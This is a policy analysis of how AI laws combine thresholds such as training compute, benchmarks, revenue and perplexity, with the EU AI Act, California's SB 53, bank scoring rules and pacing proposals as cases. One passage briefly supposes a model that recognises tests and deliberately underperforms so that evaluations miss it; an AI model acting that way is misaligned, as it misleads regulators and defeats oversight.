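Lawmakers who use several measures have to decide which models to cover when the measures give different results, as they did for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. The law can cover any model that meets at least one test ("or") or only models that meet every test ("and").

### And, or, and one test after another

Suppose two tests each miss 20% of risky models and wrongly catch 10% of safe ones, and a mistake by one test doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other. If a law joins the tests with "or", it misses a risky model only when both tests miss it, which happens to 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of them. But it wrongly catches a safe model when either test does, which happens to 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% of them. If the law joins the tests with "and", it covers only models that both tests catch, so it misses 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36% of risky models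 and wrongly catches 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of safe ones.

The number of models of each kind matters too. The table assumes 100 models, of which 10 are risky.

| Rule | Risky models covered (of 10) | Safe models covered (of 90) |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 8 | 9 |
| Either test | 9.6 | 17.1 |
| Both tests | 6.4 | 0.9 |
| Either test, then an expert test | 8.6 | 0.3 |

When the measures are joined with "or", almost two thirds of the covered models are safe. That is tolerable if the law only requires developers to fill in a form, but not if it restricts the product.

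In the last row, the tests run in sequence. The two cheap tests pick out about 27 models, and only those take an expert test, which here misses 10% of risky models and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. If the expert test cost $26,000 per model, as ARC Prize's run of GPT-6 Astra did, the regulator would spend about $700,000 instead of the $2.6 million needed to test every model. The two stages work like an "and", because a model gets the full duties only if both flag it. A risky model missed at either stage escapes those duties, so the first stage should err toward flagging too many models.

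All of this assumes that the two tests' errors are independent, which they often aren't. If half of the risky models that one test misses are also missed by the other, "or" misses 10% instead of 4%, while "and" misses 30%. If both tests always miss the same models, the second adds nothing. Training compute and training cost miss nearly the same models. A benchmark and a danger test overlap less, but both could miss a model that recognises tests and underperforms. Compute and benchmark scores make a better pair, because benchmarks can still reveal the ability of a model that needed less compute thanks to distillation, and deliberate underperformance doesn't lower a model's compute.

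Whether a law joins its measures with "and" or "or" also affects how easily companies can avoid it. If a model is covered only when it exceeds every threshold, a developer can escape by getting below whichever one is easiest, whereas if exceeding any one threshold is enough, the developer has to get below all of them.

### The EU's presumption and its exceptions

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a model can enter the systemic-risk category in either of two ways. It qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

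Article 52 lets a company try to rebut that presumption when it notifies the Commission, by arguing that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays in the category. A company that today released a model with the compute and ability of Llama 3.1 405B would have a good case, since Llama is more than 33 points behind Claude Fable 5 on Epoch AI's index. It makes sense to put the burden of proof on the company because it has the test results.

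The Commission can also designate a model below the compute line, using the seven criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute
- the kinds of input and output
- benchmark results and other evaluations of ability
- reach in the EU market, which the Commission presumes to be high at 10,000 business users
- the number of registered end users

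The annex doesn't weight the criteria or specify how many a model must meet. The first three overlap heavily, because parameter count and the amount of training data largely determine compute. A model that is large on all three has therefore met only one independent criterion, or perhaps slightly more.

The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning from a panel of independent scientists. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the panel has 60 members and has held its first meeting. The Commission has also set up a tool for whistleblowers and a channel for companies that build on other companies' models. These companies may notice that a model is unusually capable before the regulator does.

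In principle, this design corrects both kinds of error. Companies can rebut the classification of a safe model above the compute line, and the Commission can designate a risky model below it. But a company whose model is wrongly classified as risky has good reason to file arguments, whereas a missed model stays out until an office of 145 people finds time to designate it. The Commission doesn't appear to have designated any model below the line so far.

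DeepSeek-V4-Pro would be an obvious candidate for designation, since Epoch AI estimates that it is just under the compute threshold but about as capable as GPT-5. ChatGPT was designated under the Digital Services Act 11 months after its user numbers passed the Act's threshold. If designating DeepSeek-V4-Pro took that long, it would enter the category almost a year after its release. Because the model is open-weight, people could have copied it any number of times by then.

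A designated company can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Progress by its rivals might well count as a new reason, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models.

### California requires both

California's SB 53 imposes its heavier duties only on companies above both its compute and its revenue threshold. The state also has no way to designate a model that falls below the compute threshold. Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives DeepSeek's models as an example of what these rules leave out. A US government testing centre found them far easier to hijack, or to prompt into breaking their safety rules, than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

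An earlier version of the bill would have let the state's Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal of this power among the changes made to satisfy opponents. Instead, the Department of Technology must send the legislature recommendations every year, and only the legislature can change the definitions.

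Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* states the purpose of each definition. "Frontier model" should cover models at the frontier of AI development, and "large frontier developer" should cover developers that are "well-resourced". The department can then ask whether 10^26 FLOP still describes the frontier, or whether $500 million still describes a well-resourced company. It must also follow any definition in federal law, as far as that fits the purposes of SB 53. If Congress passed the Great American AI Act, California might therefore adopt a federal revenue threshold for every frontier developer.

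The California Department of Technology accepted comments on all three definitions until June 1, 2026. Its first report is due by January 1, 2027, and doesn't appear to be out yet. In November, the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* still listed which companies to cover as one of California's open choices.

Even a good recommendation would take time to become law. SB 53 took effect in the January after Newsom signed it. On the same timetable, a change recommended in January 2027 would apply from January 2028. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that the number of models above 10^26 FLOP will grow from 24 to 47 in that year. An Attorney General could have acted faster, but could also have raised the threshold quickly under industry pressure, without a public vote.

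### The weighted score for banks

Bank regulators have used another way of combining measures, a weighted score, for over a decade. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards, uses the score to identify banks whose failure could damage the world economy. These banks must hold extra capital.

The score has five parts, each worth 20%: size, links to other financial firms, how hard the bank's services would be to replace, complexity, and cross-border business. On each part, a bank's score is its share of the total for a sample of the world's largest banks. A bank with shares of 2%, 1.5%, 1%, 1.5% and 2% would average 1.6%, or 160 basis points (hundredths of a percent). The threshold is 130, so this bank would need extra capital.

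Parts of this design would suit AI. A bank's score is a share, so growth across the industry doesn't push every bank over the threshold. The capital requirement rises in steps, so less depends on any single cutoff. Supervisors can also add a bank that scores below the threshold if they have good reasons, much as the Commission can designate a model.

Averaging would suit AI models less well than banks. A bank's size, links and complexity all make its collapse more damaging, so it is reasonable to add them up, but a model's ability and its number of users concern different risks. If each counted for half, a restricted model with extreme hacking skills and no users could get the same score as a mediocre chatbot with a moderate number of users, and Claude Mythos Preview's score would have been lowered in the same way.

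Banks can also lower their scores by timing their activities, because most of the figures describe a bank on the last day of its financial year. In *Behind the scenes of the beauty contest* (2019), Behn and colleagues at the European Central Bank found that the most important banks cut back several of the relevant activities at year-end, which lowered their extra capital requirements. Banks with more to gain cut back more. These cuts can also change how the banks rank, so scoring banks relative to each other doesn't solve the problem. Berry, Khan and Rezende (2020), at the Federal Reserve, found that large American banks lowered their scores by reducing certain derivatives in the last quarter. In 2024 the Basel Committee proposed replacing year-end figures with averages over the year.

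Training compute is hard to trim in this way because it is a running total. A test score is easier, since a developer could have its model tested just before the last stage of training and then improve it. Developers can also move spending from December to January. Averages help with quantities that go up and down, such as user numbers, for which the EU's Digital Services Act already uses a six-month average. For test scores, the law needs to require another test after further training.

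### Which way should the line move?

A fixed compute threshold is simple and lets developers plan years ahead, but it covers more models every year. Kumar and Manning compared fixed thresholds with thresholds tied to the largest model trained so far. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Line | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^26 FLOP, total by year-end | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
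| Within a factor of 10 of the largest model, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |
| Within a factor of about 3 of the largest model, new that year | 6 (3–14) | 7 (2–16) | 8 (3–15) | 8 (3–17) |

The first row is a running total, while the other two count only each year's new models. A regulator that gets about 15 new models every year can plan its staffing, but one that uses a fixed threshold has to keep growing. When Kumar and Manning tried the method on past years, the true number of models within a factor of 10 was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. All four were inside the method's intervals, though its median for 2021 was only 9. The actual number in a given year could therefore easily be 8 or 30 instead of about 15.

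A legislature could get a similar effect by regularly reviewing a fixed threshold or scheduling increases to it. On the same forecasts, 24 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026, and 27 will exceed 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2028. Raising the threshold tenfold over those two years, or about 3.2-fold a year, would keep the number of models above it roughly constant.

But a threshold that follows the number of models stops tracking a fixed level of danger. Pistillo and colleagues cite a rate of algorithmic progress that halves the compute needed for a given ability every nine months. If that rate holds, a threshold meant to keep covering the same ability would have to fall about 2.5-fold a year, and the gap between the two thresholds would grow by a factor of eight every year. No compute threshold can serve both purposes, so whoever reviews it needs to know which one it is for. California's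 aim of covering models "at the frontier" requires a rising threshold. A law about help with biological weapons would require a falling one, and would soon need another measure, because the falling threshold would cover thousands of harmless models.

The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its thresholds when necessary for them to "reflect the state of the art", for example because of algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. The Commission does this through delegated acts, a kind of secondary law that it adopts itself. Parliament and the EU's member governments then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. This is probably faster than passing a new law in California. But the Commission doesn't appear to have moved the 10^25 threshold, although in 2025 Erben and colleagues recommended raising it tenfold.

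A threshold set at a fraction of the largest model's training compute wouldn't need a new decision each time, but someone would have to know how much compute that model used. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A threshold at a tenth of that would cover GPT-5, at an estimated 6.6 × 10^25, but not Llama 3.1 405B. If Grok 4 actually took 7 × 10^26, the threshold would exclude GPT-5 too. A regulator that receives confidential figures from developers could set the threshold more accurately, but it would have to publish it, and rivals could multiply by ten to work out the leader's compute.

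The leading company would also change the threshold for everyone else. If it trained a model with 10^28 FLOP, the threshold would jump to 10^27, and the duties would no longer apply to models that had been close to the frontier the day before. Kumar and Manning suggest fixing the threshold for a period such as three months, based on the largest model at the start. This gives developers some notice, although a training run can last longer than three months. A law could also limit how far the threshold may rise at each review.

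It would help to make the category harder to leave than to enter. In the EU, an online service enters the strictest category at 45 million monthly users, but the Commission can remove it only after a full year below that number, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. Roblox, which the Commission designated on the same day as ChatGPT, had estimated its average at 46.6 million, so without the one-year rule, one weak summer could have taken it out of the category. For an open-weight model, even a year may be too short, because people can keep using the copies they have downloaded.

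A threshold tied to the best model, instead of the largest, follows ability directly. But it needs an agreed test and, as the one-year rule showed, doesn't necessarily keep the group of covered models small.

### How much stronger is "much stronger"?

A recent proposal would depend even more on comparing models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlined a law for frontier developers that includes a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company that finished a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next frontier models, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.

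Anthropic has itself adopted a shorter version, a 14-day wait that could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes a different trigger, any model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", so a small improvement is enough. Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate and compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in fog near a cliff. One METR evaluation also takes about 14 days, which leaves little time to act on the results.

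A law would need to define "much" as a number. The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year, so the legislature might choose 7 points, or half a year's progress. That is roughly the smallest gap the index can detect between two of the newest models, because the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 alone is 6.5 points wide. Companies release new models more often than every six months, so they could improve by 3 points at a time and never trigger a waiting period. To prevent this, the law should compare each model with the last one that completed a waiting period, rather than the one just before it.

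The law would also have to choose which model to compare a new one against. If the baseline is the company's own last model, a laggard that catches up with its rivals has to wait, while a leader that improves in smaller steps doesn't. If the baseline is the best model anywhere, a company needs to know how strong its rivals' unreleased models are.

User counts and revenue don't help here because the danger comes from a single unreleased model. Training compute is available in time but doesn't reflect better algorithms, which are what an AI researcher would produce. A general index of abilities is closer, but the ability that matters is AI research. Diario TI, citing TechCrunch, reports that METR found Anthropic's rate of progress had almost doubled in a year, mainly because of its own AI. This is close to the right measure, but Anthropic withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons.

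One clear advantage of perplexity, which OpenAI has proposed for limits shared between companies, is that a developer can measure it during pre-training, before anybody can use the finished model for research. According to a METR comment quoted by thezvi, perplexity is a much better guide than compute, since much of the acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's own measurements to start the discussion.

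However, the values are close together. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 (lower is better). Sharp gains in cybersecurity and mathematics came below 0.80, and at about 0.76 models began regularly solving mathematical problems that had been open for years. The drop from 0.80 to 0.76 is half the size of the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so a legal threshold would have to be accurate to about a hundredth.

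The scores also come from OpenAI's private code and are hard to compare with other companies' scores. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief raised the same objection. A regulator could partly fix this by keeping a secret collection of text and counting errors per character rather than per token, since companies divide text into tokens differently. A company that trains on more code would still do better on code. Pachocki hasn't proposed a value for the first limit.

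California may try something simpler. In November 2026 a panel of experts convened by Governor Newsom recommended that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The panel also wanted the government to be able to limit the use of AI to design AI. Companies can calculate this computing power from their own records, without anyone having to judge whether one model is much stronger than another. But AI now writes most of the leading laboratories' code, so the state would have to define which of that work counts as automated development.

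### Certainty and cost

The two main sources of advice on thresholds recommend fairly similar combinations. Heim and Koessler would use compute as an initial filter, then evaluations to set the safeguards. Bommasani and colleagues consider compute the most attractive cost measure for now, but would combine it with other measures for most purposes. They find risk evaluations and evidence of a model's actual impact promising but harder to put into practice. They also want legislators to be able to change a measure's value or replace the measure entirely. California's review can recommend a replacement because it covers the definitions. The Commission can add benchmarks and indicators by delegated act, but the Act's presumption would still be written in FLOP.

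The main objection to combining measures is that companies can no longer tell whether the law applies to them. A developer can work out before training whether a model will exceed 10^25 FLOP, but not whether the Commission will designate a smaller model under seven unweighted criteria. This uncertainty matters most to small companies, which may not have a lawyer. But developers can also see exactly how to avoid a completely predictable rule, and the harm from uncertainty depends on what designation requires. If a newly designated company first had to submit its test results, and the heavier duties followed only after the regulator had examined them, an unexpected designation would mean some weeks of work. Under the AI Act, designation instead brings all the systemic-risk duties.

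Changing the threshold also creates uncertainty, because a company may spend months and tens of millions of dollars on a training run that was below the old threshold when it started but is above the new one before it ends. The law could apply whichever threshold was in force on the first day of training, but companies would then hurry to start runs before the threshold was lowered, and might describe later work as part of the same run. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards a model's total compute, which makes it hard to say when a run has ended.

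Each additional measure also costs money to report and check. Companies usually already have figures such as compute and user numbers, so capability tests are the main expense. If a law joins its measures with "or", a company could be exempt only by showing that its model is below every threshold, so even the developer of a small model might have to pay for a full set of tests. A law can avoid this by using "or" only for figures that companies already have and one or two cheap benchmarks, and leaving the expensive tests to the second stage.
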